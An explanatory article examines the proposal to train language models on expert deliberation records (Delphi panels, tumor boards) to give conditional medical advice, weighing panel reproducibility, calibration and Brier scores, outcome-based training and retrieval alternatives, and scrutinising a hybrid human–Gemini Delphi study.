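# Training language models on expert deliberation records to reason under uncertainty

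## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

Training language models on expert deliberation records is a proposed way of teaching AI systems to advise on questions that the evidence does not settle. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. A deliberation record is a written or transcribed account of how several experts reasoned about a question, including both their reasons and their conclusion. The hope is that a model trained on such records will give advice that specifies whom it applies to, at what stage and with how much certainty, instead of one general answer. Most of the work so far comes from medicine, where panels of specialists already discuss or vote on questions that clinical trials have left open.

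A typical question concerns prostate cancer that has spread widely but still responds to hormone treatment. Doctors can combine three drugs: one that lowers testosterone, a chemotherapy drug, and a newer drug that interferes with the hormone's signal to the cancer. In *Management of patients with advanced prostate cancer*, Gillessen, Turco and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of 106 voting specialists whether patients fit enough for chemotherapy should get all three. Of those who answered, 54% said yes for most patients, 40% said yes only for selected patients, and 6% said usually not. The organizers had decided in advance that consensus required 75% agreement on one answer, so the published verdict is "no consensus", with a note that 94% favored the combination for at least some patients.

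The 40% were 42 specialists who chose "selected patients", in effect answering "it depends". A follow-up question asked what it depends on and offered three factors. Of the 90 people who replied, 57% chose the amount of cancer, 31% chose whether it had already spread at first diagnosis, and 12% chose the patient's biological age. At least 48 of these replies came from people who had given a different answer to the main question, even though the form invited them to abstain, so a reader cannot tell which factor mattered to the 42. Experts also could not name a fourth factor or say that they weigh two of them together.

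The results do preserve the conditions that the organizers wrote into the questions. For example, the organizers asked about the same three-drug combination for several groups of patients. The share of panelists recommending it for most patients was 54% for widespread disease in general, 34% for widespread disease that appeared some time after the original diagnosis, and 2 to 3% for limited spread. A reader could infer from those numbers alone that the extent of the disease matters a great deal. The answers to other questions are much less informative. When the organizers asked about removing the pelvic lymph nodes of certain patients whose scans were clear, 22 panelists chose "Yes, but only in selected patients", and the report does not describe those patients.

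Even the organizers have to guess at the reasons behind some votes. The panel split over Decipher, a test that can help doctors decide whether to add drug treatment to radiotherapy. Gillessen and colleagues suspect that the split may reflect the test's scarcity outside the United States, although they had told panelists to assume that every test was available. Doubts about the test would call for quite different advice than lack of access to it, but readers can't tell the two apart from the vote count.

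Consensus research often leaves experts' reasons out of the published record. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. Questionnaires most often combined rating scales with open questions, so experts could often answer in their own words. Yet 62% of the studies did not report how the written answers were analyzed. This is evidence of poor documentation and does not prove that the researchers ignored the answers, but readers of the published articles cannot tell either way. Sometimes the reasons are never written down. In *Identification of Response Options to Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining*, a survey about mining in Ghana, only some respondents used the comment box, and much of the discussion took place informally between polls.

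### The proposal and its four claims

In August 2025, two researchers at Google Research suggested using the reasons experts give for their judgements, which are usually lost, to help develop AI systems. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) is mainly about running better expert panels. In its design, a small group of senior experts rates a list of statements and justifies each rating in writing, while Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the same questions from published sources. Near the end, Speed and Metwally propose that curated datasets from such studies "might contribute" to more trustworthy AI systems for particular fields, able to support "complex reasoning under uncertainty". In their conclusion they go further and describe the experts as "teachers" of future systems.

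The study involved no model training. It used Gemini as it was, and the paper does not compare a model before and after training. The proposal is a hypothesis about how the study's deliberation records could be useful.

Liu, Long and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fertility treatment in their 2026 paper, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*. They argued that medical AI has enough raw clinical data but lacks data recording why clinicians made their decisions. They considered it prohibitively expensive to have experts write such explanations by hand on a large scale, so they tested whether a language model could write them for specialists to check. Expert panels are also attractive because of cost, since their members already spend time on a hard question and some already write down why they answered as they did.

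The proposal contains four separate claims:

- The records contain reasoning that the published literature lacks.
- A model can learn that reasoning from the records.
- What the model learns carries over to new cases.
- People who use the model make better decisions.

Each can fail even if the ones above it hold, and the sections below test them in turn.

Researchers can check whether the records contain anything new before training a model, by comparing what experts write with what is already in print. Speed and Metwally offer a hint that the records do. The experts in their study cited hands-on experience, practical feasibility and the timing of a treatment, which Gemini never did in its justifications. However, the study barred Gemini from paywalled articles and commercial textbooks, so the reasons missing from its answers may already be published there.

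It is hard to judge whether a model has learned the experts' reasoning, because it may only have learned to imitate their style. The experts on the exercise panels used qualifiers such as "if fatigue permits". A model could repeat the phrase without having learned any rule for how much fatigue is too much, and it would then sound careful while giving everybody the same plan. One way to check is to change the condition in the question and see whether the advice changes.

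A model carries over to new cases if it can handle a patient, a drug or a combination of circumstances that no panel in the training data discussed. Developers can test this only on cases kept out of training. Success on those cases would not show whether anyone makes better decisions with the model. A doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and a model that agrees perfectly with a panel will repeat the panel's mistakes. To find out whether decisions improve, researchers need to compare those made with and without the model, and preferably then check what happened to the patients.

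### Delphi studies, tumor boards and three kinds of record

A Delphi study is a structured survey of experts, usually anonymous and repeated in rounds, that looks for points of agreement. Schifano and Niederberger give it three defining features: the respondents have specialized knowledge, they can respond at least twice, and they see the group's results and can react to them. Anonymity is meant to keep the most senior or forceful person from swaying the others. A facilitator writes the questions, summarizes the answers and judges whether the experts agree. For example, *Delphi consensus recommendations for the management of chronic insomnia in Canada* (Morin, Khullar and colleagues, 2024) reports a vote by sixteen sleep specialists on statements about treatment. A statement passed if at least 75% of the voters agreed or strongly agreed, and thirty-seven recommendations did.

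At a tumor board, specialists from several fields, such as surgery, radiology and radiation oncology, meet in person to review one cancer patient's history and scans and agree on a plan. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built from public recordings of such meetings. It describes a case in which someone proposed a second course of radiation to the area where the prostate had been. The radiation oncologist pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 gray there (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose), and the board dropped the idea. After 32 turns of discussion, it settled on watching the patient and tracking how fast his PSA, a blood protein used to follow the disease, was doubling.

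These procedures leave behind records of three kinds, and a model could learn different things from each.

A final consensus is the most common kind of deliberation record and the least detailed. It consists of the statements that passed, often with the response distribution, meaning the share of experts who chose each possible answer. The insomnia recommendations and the prostate cancer votes are examples. A final consensus may include conditional recommendations, which is advice that holds only under stated conditions, but only where someone wrote the condition into the statement. Percentages also don't show how the experts came to agree. As Schifano and Niederberger note, some experts may move toward the majority just to end the survey, and their votes look the same as those of experts whom the argument convinced.

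Separate written justifications add each expert's reason for a rating. The hybrid Delphi study required one for every item. However, it ran a single round in which the facilitator could ask for clarification but the experts did not answer one another, so it was not quite a Delphi study by Schifano and Niederberger's definition. A record of this kind can show that two people reached the same rating for incompatible reasons, but not whether either would have changed their mind after reading the other's. The guidance printed in Speed and Metwally's appendices also consists of principles merged from the whole panel, without the individual justifications that a model would need. For example, on how runners should handle sessions missed through early fatigue, it says only that experts differ between preserving the plan and adapting it at once, and that no single rule applies.

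A live exchange is the only one of the three in which people answer each other and change their minds. In the radiation case, a final consensus would recommend surveillance and might never mention radiation. If the specialists had written their justifications separately, the file would contain one argument for radiation and one against, with nothing to show that a single fact about an earlier dose would settle the question. The transcript records the proposal, the objection and the withdrawal in order. However, a live meeting lacks the protection of anonymity because everyone in the room knows who is speaking, and a junior doctor's silence is easy to mistake for agreement.

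Some Delphi studies fall between separate justifications and live exchange. In *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, the organizers asked panelists for their arguments after each rating and included summaries of the arguments for and against in the next round. One proposed standard was whether professionals had taken repeated measurements "independently". After suggestions from the panel, the organizers changed this to whether the professionals had taken them without knowing the earlier scores. They sometimes revised a proposal even after it had passed their 67% threshold, because somebody had made a good point. Such a record captures people responding to reasons, although through the organizers' summaries. Most Delphi studies mainly return statistics to the panel.

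### Training and calibration

Two training methods recur in the work on these records. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further to reproduce example texts. For a tumor board, the input could be a summary of the patient's case and the target text could be the discussion and the plan that followed. The model predicts the target one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts it to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, where x is the case summary and yₜ is the token at position t. Li and colleagues trained a small model on recorded board discussions in this way. The model learns to reproduce the gaps in the records as well as the insights. For example, if a record contains "only in selected patients" with no further explanation, a model learns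 to write the phrase without explaining it.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method needs no text to imitate, so it suits cases where the outcome of a discussion is on file but an example answer is not. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on how closely the model's conclusion matched the real board's decision. But a reward based on the conclusion does little to shape the argument directly, so a model could reach the board's decision through reasoning that no specialist would accept.

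Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of being free of cancer in five years. If about 70 of them are, the model is well calibrated at 70%. It is fully calibrated if the same match holds at every probability it gives. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30% of all patients relapse, a model that assigns every patient a 30% chance of relapse is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

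A panel's vote shows how doctors divide and is not a probability of this sort. When 54% of specialists recommend three drugs for most patients, it does not follow that the drugs have a 54% chance of helping, or that the majority has a 54% chance of being right. A model could learn to predict such votes almost exactly and still be badly calibrated about patients. Checking its calibration would require data on how the patients fared, which a record of votes does not contain.

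## Deciding whether to train on expert judgment

A model trained on deliberation records learns what experts would say about a question. Developers can instead train a model on what turned out to be true, using past cases with recorded outcomes. The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a tumor board is considering a new drug for a patient. A model trained on the board's earlier discussions would predict whether the board will recommend the drug, while a model trained on earlier patients' files would predict whether the tumor will shrink. If the board tends to be too hopeful about new drugs, the first model will reproduce that optimism in its predictions.

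Expert judgment is a sensible target only where experts are reliable. Their reliability is hard to check directly, because people usually convene a panel when nobody knows the answer. Some evidence comes from coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart by surgery or by widening the arteries. Patients tended to do better when their treatment agreed with an expert panel's ratings, though those patients may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers have more often checked whether a second panel would reach the same conclusion as the first, which is easier to test.

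### How often two panels agree

If two panels give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, so the more often panels disagree, the less accurate they can be on average. We can infer less about accuracy from agreement, because both panels may have made the same mistake.

Much of this research concerns the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a variant of the Delphi study. The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to find out which medical procedures doctors use too much or too little. Experts read a review of the literature, anonymously rate a procedure from 1 to 9 for many kinds of patient, discuss the results and may then rate again. As *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains, a procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, provided that the panelists don't disagree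 too widely. One definition of disagreement is that at least one panelist rated the procedure 1 to 3 and at least one rated it 7 to 9.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the method three times each for coronary revascularization and hysterectomy (removal of the uterus). For each procedure, they drew three panels of nine experts at random from the same list of nominees, and the panels rated the same scenarios without contact with one another. The panels agreed on whether revascularization was inappropriate in 94 to 96% of scenarios. For hysterectomy, agreement ranged from 70 to 88%.

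Those percentages flatter the method, because panels that rate almost every scenario the same way will often agree by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For inappropriate revascularization it was 0.52, even though the panels agreed about 95% of the time. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a chance rate of about 90%, so the panels achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomy and 0.83 for necessary revascularization. After correcting for chance, the panels agreed more about which patients needed the heart procedure than about which patients should not have it.

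Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, for example from 10% to 20% of patients. They concluded that the ratings may help to compare populations but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. This warning matters for anyone who wants to train a model on a single panel, because most of these models are meant to advise on individual patients.

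Separate panels can also reach different conclusions even when discussion reduces disagreement within them. In *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) asked four online panels which of eleven features define "continuous quality improvement", an approach to running hospitals. The panelists rated the features, discussed them anonymously for a week and rated them again. Disagreement within the panels fell in 36 of 43 comparisons, but the four panels agreed on the status of only five of the eleven features (kappa = 0.36). For example, after the discussion, two panels passed the two-thirds threshold for calling the use of evidence important (70% and 72%), while the other two did not (50% and 56%). A model trained on either of the first two panels would learn that the use of evidence belongs in the definition, along with a persuasive discussion that led to that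 conclusion.

The panels were asked what a term should mean, which may have no correct answer, and two of them had only ten members left by the last round. The result still shows that a discussion can persuade people even when a different group of experts does not reach the same conclusion.

Individual doctors vary even more. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* compared the ratings of an official panel with those of a separate group of physicians. The two groups put 84% of the scenarios in the same category, but individual physicians' agreement with the panel ranged from a kappa of 0.05, barely above chance, to 0.76. Training on a record of one doctor's reasoning is therefore much riskier than training on a panel's conclusion, unless the developer has other evidence that the doctor is good.

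### Why a share of experts is not a probability

The prostate cancer votes showed that a panel's split is not a probability. The two can differ widely because a vote records only whether each expert thinks the chance is above 50%, not how far above. If six experts each believe that a patient has a 60% chance of responding to a drug, all six would vote that they expect a response, and the share voting yes would be 100%.

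The Brier score measures how serious such a mistake is. For a forecast that gives an event probability f, the score is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average the score over many forecasts. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose five of six experts expect a response, and that such patients respond 60% of the time. A model that uses the vote share as its forecast would predict 5/6, or about 0.83. In the 60% of cases where the patient responds, the penalty is (1 − 0.83)², or about 0.028. In the other 40% it is 0.83², or about 0.694. The average penalty is 0.6 × 0.028 + 0.4 × 0.694 = 0.294. A forecast of 0.60 would have an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.240. Even a forecast of 0.50 for every patient, which uses no information about them, would do better than the vote share, at 0.250.

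If the true rate is p, the average score for a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for missing the true rate, and it is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster who wants a low score therefore has no reason to exaggerate.

The vote may still be useful. If a developer found that 60% of patients with five votes out of six responded, the model could learn to convert vote shares into response rates, but this requires knowing the patients' outcomes. Without them, the honest choice is to present a split vote only as disagreement among experts. Developers can train a model to do this using the distribution of experts' answers, as a later section describes. Medical educators already use such splits to score script concordance tests, which give more credit for answers that more panelists chose.

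### Training on outcomes

The main alternative to using expert judgment is to take the right answers from later records. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, using MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized records from intensive-care patients at one hospital. They took 702 hospital admissions, put the notes from each in chronological order and picked a random moment before the patient went home or died. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the notes up to that moment and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would receive dialysis, need a breathing tube or die in the hospital. In a separate step, Gemini read the later notes and marked each question yes or no. This produced 6,900 questions without any doctor having to label them, and the answer to about a quarter of them was yes.

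Turtel and colleagues kept 500 questions for testing and used the rest to train gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. They left the original weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small set of added ones. Four times for each question, the model read the earlier notes, wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability p. The reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. Like the Brier score, this rule favors stating the true probability, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen loses about 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%.

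The table compares the forecasts on the test questions. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster is from perfect calibration, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The same 24.8% for every question | 0.200 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5 without special training | 0.146 | 0.042 |

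Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than it would have been if every patient had been given the same probability. When one question had the answer yes and another had the answer no, the model assigned the higher probability to the first about 70% of the time, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that this didn't improve its Brier score. Training raised the 70% to 80% and corrected most of the miscalibration.

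GPT-5, with no training on these records, did almost exactly as well as the model trained on them. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0004 on 500 questions, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. A hospital with access to a strong general model therefore has less reason to train a model on such records than the improvement over gpt-oss-120b suggests.

Turtel and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning improved. They had Gemini compare 50 pairs of answers without identifying which came from the trained model, and it rated the trained model's answer better overall in 84% of them. If this result is reliable, developers could improve a model's reasoning without examples of expert reasoning. But no doctor judged the answers, and the researchers had also used Gemini to write the questions and determine the correct answers.

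The data come from a single hospital, and its practices may be out of date. Gemini may have misread some of the later notes when it marked the answers. Turtel and colleagues also acknowledge that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 may have been trained on MIMIC-III, since their developers have not disclosed the training data.

Another problem is that many of the "outcomes" are doctors' decisions. Dialysis, transfusions and drugs to raise blood pressure all start when a doctor orders them. A model that predicts these events well has partly learned to predict the expert judgment of the doctors at that hospital. Deaths and laboratory results are better evidence of how the patient was doing, although they also depend on the treatment the doctors chose.

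For the same reason, a model that forecasts well may still give bad advice. The model learned to predict what would happen under the care that patients actually received. Its training data didn't show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, a model may learn to associate the drug with death even if it saves lives. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but expert panels usually discuss questions that trials have left open.

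### When there are no outcomes to train on

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful for training. In the prostate cancer vote described earlier, specialists disagreed about giving three drugs at once. A developer who wanted to train on patient survival would have to wait years for the results, and by then doctors might be choosing between different drugs.

For other treatments there are no outcomes, because nobody has tried them on the patients in question. Trials often leave out very old people and those with several diseases, and doctors may avoid a drug in such patients because they suspect it is dangerous. Specialists can still reason from how the drug works and how similar patients have fared. Their reasoning may be wrong, but there are no outcomes to check it against.

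Waiting for outcomes won't settle value judgments. In the RAND/UCLA method, a procedure is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside, according to *Management of Infants with Brief Resolved Unexplained Events (BRUE)*. Outcome data can show how many patients an operation helps and how many it injures, but somebody still has to decide how many injuries are acceptable. It isn't obvious that a panel of specialists should decide this, since patients may weigh pain, risk and extra months of life quite differently from their doctors.

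A single recommendation often depends on both a question of fact, such as whether chemotherapy prolongs life in a certain group, and a question of values, such as whether four extra months justify the side effects. A deliberation record that separates the two is more useful than one that reports only the experts' verdict, because developers can replace the factual part when a new trial is published and keep the rest.

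### Supplying the records when the model answers

Developers can use expert records without training on them. They can store the records, search for the ones that resemble a new case and add those to the model's input along with the question. A hospital can then replace an outdated record the same day without retraining the model, and a doctor can open the retrieved records to see what the advice relied on. But the search may find nothing relevant. Training might help in such cases if it has taught the model a way of reasoning that carries over.

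*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025) tested reasoning traces both as examples in the prompt and as training data. A language model, not experts, wrote more than 500,000 traces for medical exam questions, given passages from Wikipedia and the correct answer. In one set of experiments, models saw two similar questions with traces just before the test question. Another set used supervised fine-tuning on about 34,000 of the traces. The baseline in both was a model that saw two similar questions with answers but no traces.

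Supplying traces as examples was clearly better than training on them when the test questions came from the same exams as the traces. For the two small models that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested both ways, supplying traces raised accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points, while training raised it by less than 3. On an exam collection that wasn't used to write the traces, they report that training helped more, raising accuracy by 4.8 points compared with 1.8 for supplying traces.

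The second comparison is weaker evidence for training than it seems. The 1.8 figure is an average over ten models, some much larger, while the 4.8 covers only the two small ones. Supplied traces raised those two models' accuracy on the unfamiliar exams by about 4.3 points, nearly as much as training did. One of the two gained more from training and the other from the supplied traces, and combining both methods gave the best results.

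Supplied medical traces seem to help partly by showing models how an answer should be worked out, even when the worked example is about something else. When Ferrazzi and colleagues chose the two examples at random, nine models still gained an average of 4.7 points on one of the familiar exams and 2.5 on the unfamiliar ones.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that uses real expert reasoning from published case conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. At these conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, a doctor works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. Despite the paper's title, the system involves no additional training. For each new case, it finds the two most similar cases among more than 6,000 and gives the model the sections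 in which the doctors weighed the possible diagnoses. The model can then run up to 25 searches of a library of 1.6 million article abstracts.

On text-only questions, Dr. CaBot scored 81%, while o3, the OpenAI model it uses, scored 76% without the added tools. Buckley and colleagues did not report how much of that gain came from the two case discussions. Some of it probably came from the article search, because one task was to find the source for a medical claim, and the tools doubled o3's success there from 27% to 54%.

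The case discussions did help the system sound like an expert, which was their stated purpose. Five physicians read its write-ups alongside those of the original doctors and correctly identified the author in only 16 of 62 attempts. Matching an expert's diagnoses is a greater achievement. Buckley and colleagues also gave the system referral letters for 72 patients whose diseases had baffled their doctors, and it identified the right category of disease for 50 of them. In a subset of 26 patients whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, it identified the right category for 10.

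Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* that developers overrate specialized training. They compared general models with older models built for medicine on 216 true-or-false questions. The best medical model, PubMedBERT, got 81% right and the best general model got 79%, a difference of about four questions. Ray and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity during answering in a direction calculated from correct and incorrect examples. This raised the general model to 84% and PubMedBERT to 85%.

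The result counts against the idea that a medical model is always better, but it has limited bearing on deliberation records, because the adjustment supplies no expert text and a true-or-false question doesn't allow a conditional answer. None of the three studies compared training on an expert panel's discussions with supplying the same discussions at answer time. They do support trying the second option first, since it is cheaper and has worked well wherever researchers have tested it.

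### Where models already match the experts

Imitating experts makes less sense once a model is as good as they are. A model that learns from many experts can do somewhat better than a typical expert, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

In forecasting, AI systems have nearly caught up with human experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that season by an average of 0.26 points per question. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least as large as the summer 2026 one would occur by chance about 94% of the time. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters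 on ForecastBench*, written by the organizers of another contest, makes a slightly stronger claim. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

The best people still outperform the best individual systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer season, and a team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points. A developer could learn something from those four if it could identify them in advance.

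In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of doctors and MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that on 304 very difficult published cases, the system was right in 83%, general physicians in 22%, and physicians with textbooks and internet search in 36%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the simulated panel added more.

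These doctors were general physicians working alone, not experts who would be chosen for a panel. Сизов points out that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or to a team, and Microsoft tested neither. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish whether patients would do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to train a diagnostic model on the opinions of general physicians, since a model can already outperform them on hard cases.

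Both comparisons were possible because the questions had answers that someone could look up. A forecast comes true or it doesn't, and a published case ends with a diagnosis. Developers can also train on these answers, so they need expert judgment least in these fields. Nobody can look up whether three drugs are worth the side effects for a frail patient. Nobody has shown that models beat specialists on such questions, and it is not clear what beating them would mean.

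### A decision rule

A developer can work through the choice in this order:

1. If the answers to the questions will be known soon enough to collect, train on outcomes. Check whether those outcomes are really decisions that doctors made.
2. If they won't be, put a sample of the questions to a second panel. Where the two panels disagree, the model should learn that experts are divided, and not one panel's verdict.
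3. Supply the records to a strong general model when it answers, and measure whether they help.
4. Train on the records only if training improves on that result, using cases that the records don't cover.

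## Collecting experts' reasons in a hybrid Delphi study

In the hybrid Delphi study behind the training proposal, Speed and Metwally used both the experts' ratings and their written reasons to decide whether a panel agreed. In the first of three phases, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus sources. In the second, Gemini and six sleep specialists answered the same 20 questions about insomnia. In the third, one panel of six senior experts answered a long questionnaire about endurance running, another answered one about strength training, and Gemini answered both.

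### How the study collected reasons

The facilitator began by writing the items, the statements that the experts rate. For running and strength training, the facilitator reviewed the research with Gemini's help. The items covered basic principles and points where the right advice was likely to depend on circumstances. The running questionnaire contained 143 fixed items and 36 marked "Other", where experts could propose an alternative and rate it. The follow-up question in the prostate cancer survey did not offer this option. The published results for running cover only the fixed items.

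The facilitator also restricted Gemini to open-access research, public guidelines, government reports and approved websites. Gemini had to give the most weight to guidelines and high-quality research reviews, report conflicts between sources, and avoid extrapolating. The facilitator checked its answers for accuracy, completeness and nuance, and repeated the process if they fell short. The results therefore describe Gemini working under an expert supervisor, who may have caught mistakes that would otherwise have remained.

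A recruitment service found and paid the experts. Each training panel had four coaches and two academics with practical experience. The experts rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and explained each rating in writing. If a reason was unclear or did not fit the rating, the facilitator could ask the expert to clarify it.

If every senior expert answered every fixed item, the insomnia, running and strength questionnaires produced about 1,900 reasons. That is a lot for one person to read and label, but it would make a small training set. Ferrazzi and colleagues, for example, trained their models on about 34,000 reasoning traces.

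### Sorting the reasons and measuring agreement

The facilitator labeled each reason with one or more of seven types chosen in advance. The table gives an invented example of each and shows which types Gemini used in the insomnia comparison; the experts used all seven.

| Type of reason | Invented example | Used by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | "If the patient is willing to try it" | Yes |
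| Condition about a group | "For patients over 65" | Yes |
| Condition about timing or stage | "Once sleep has started to improve" | No |
| Evidence | "Several trials support it" | Yes |
| Experience | "My patients rarely keep it up" | No |
| Practicality | "Few clinics offer it" | No |
| Principle | "Regular hours steady the body clock" | Yes |

The facilitator then used the ratings and the reasons together to put each item into one of four categories:

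| Category | Definition | Experts needed out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | At least 75% chose 4 or 5, or at least 75% chose 1 or 2, for shared reasons that apply generally | Five |
| Conditional consensus | Ratings vary, but the reasons point to common conditions under which the advice holds | No minimum |
| Operational consensus | 67 to 74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations | Four |
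| Divergent (no consensus) | The experts' ratings or reasons cannot be reconciled | Not applicable |

Four out of six is 66.7%, so an item can reach operational consensus only if the facilitator rounds up.

Conditional consensus matters most for the training proposal. Suppose three experts approve of lifting weights to the point of failure because it helps advanced lifters, and three oppose it because it is dangerous for beginners. An ordinary Delphi study would report a 50–50 split. The facilitator of a hybrid study could instead record that the technique suits advanced lifters but not beginners, which is more useful to a coach. But conditional consensus has no numerical threshold, so someone has to judge whether the experts' reasons are compatible.

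### Reproducing published consensus

The six sources in the first phase covered insomnia, shoulder pain, concussion, low back pain, high blood pressure and the definition of sedentary behavior. The facilitator turned their conclusions into statements for Gemini to rate. For sources with a panel, Gemini was supposed to use only evidence from before the panel began work. If the start date was unknown, the facilitator set the cutoff at least nine months before publication.

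In their results, Speed and Metwally report that Gemini fully matched the published conclusion on 38 of 40 statements (95%) and partly matched it on the other two. But in their discussion, they give the figure as 84% of 32 statements. Their appendix lists 53 statements, with 46 full matches (87%), six partial matches and one disagreement. In that one case, Gemini's answer disagreed with the published experts' view that doctors can diagnose a certain kind of shoulder pain without special physical tests.

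The figure of 32 may exclude the statements on insomnia. The appendix has 33 statements on the other topics, 27 of them full matches, and 27 out of 32 is 84%. The figure of 40 has no equally simple explanation.

All three figures are high, but a respondent who agreed with everything would have done about as well. According to the appendix, the published experts agreed with 52 of the 53 statements and were divided on the other. Gemini agreed with 50 of those 52 and gave a neutral rating where the experts were divided, so its answers matched theirs in direction on 51 statements. A better test would include many statements that experts reject.

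Gemini's training data may also have included the answers, because all six sources came out before Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Telling a model to ignore such information does not work reliably. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with forecasting questions about events that the models' training data could have covered. Models told to disregard everything after a certain date still had an advantage on those questions, even when their written reasoning mentioned nothing later.

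For two topics, the permitted sources probably contained the answers. The low back pain statements come from *Evidence‐based treatment recommendations for neck and low back pain across Europe* (Corp, Mansell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 17 guidelines. The source cutoff for a review was its publication date, so Gemini could consult any of those guidelines that were public. For sedentary behavior, *Sedentary Behavior Research Network (SBRN)* by Tremblay, Aubert and colleagues (2017) largely kept a definition that the same network had published in 2012. To reproduce these conclusions, Gemini had to summarize existing positions, which is easier than predicting what a panel will decide.

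The appendix also lists levels of expert agreement that don't match these two sources. Corp and colleagues graded each treatment by how consistently the guidelines recommended it and how good those guidelines were, and had no panel voting on statements. They rated the support for reassuring patients with back pain as "weak", while the appendix shows at least 90% agreement that doctors should do it. They also found the guidelines inconsistent on anti-inflammatory painkillers, but the appendix shows 75 to 89% agreement on using them first.

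For sedentary behavior, the appendix describes a panel of 53 people and two rounds, but Tremblay and colleagues report that 87 people completed a single rating survey. The appendix also reports at least 90% agreement that "physical inactivity" should be distinct from sedentary behavior. The survey had no question about the term "physical inactivity", because nobody had suggested changing its definition. It is unclear where the appendix's percentages came from, and the comparison with Gemini depends on their accuracy.

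### The insomnia comparison

The second phase was a better test, because the six sleep specialists gave new answers that could not have been in Gemini's training data. Gemini's ratings fell in the same band (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority of the panel on 19 of 20 items. However, the items came from the insomnia source used in the first phase, where the published panel had agreed with 19 of 20 items, so a model that agreed with every item would probably have scored well here too.

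Speed and Metwally give the cutoff for the evidence Gemini could use as February 2025 in their methods section but December 2023 in their results section. The Canadian panel behind these questions published its recommendations in 2024, so Gemini may have been able to look up its conclusions if the later cutoff is correct.

The specialists' and Gemini's answers differed only on dual orexin receptor antagonists, a newer class of sleeping pill that acts on the brain's system for staying awake. The specialists gave mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing. Gemini endorsed the drugs without qualification because they work in the short term.

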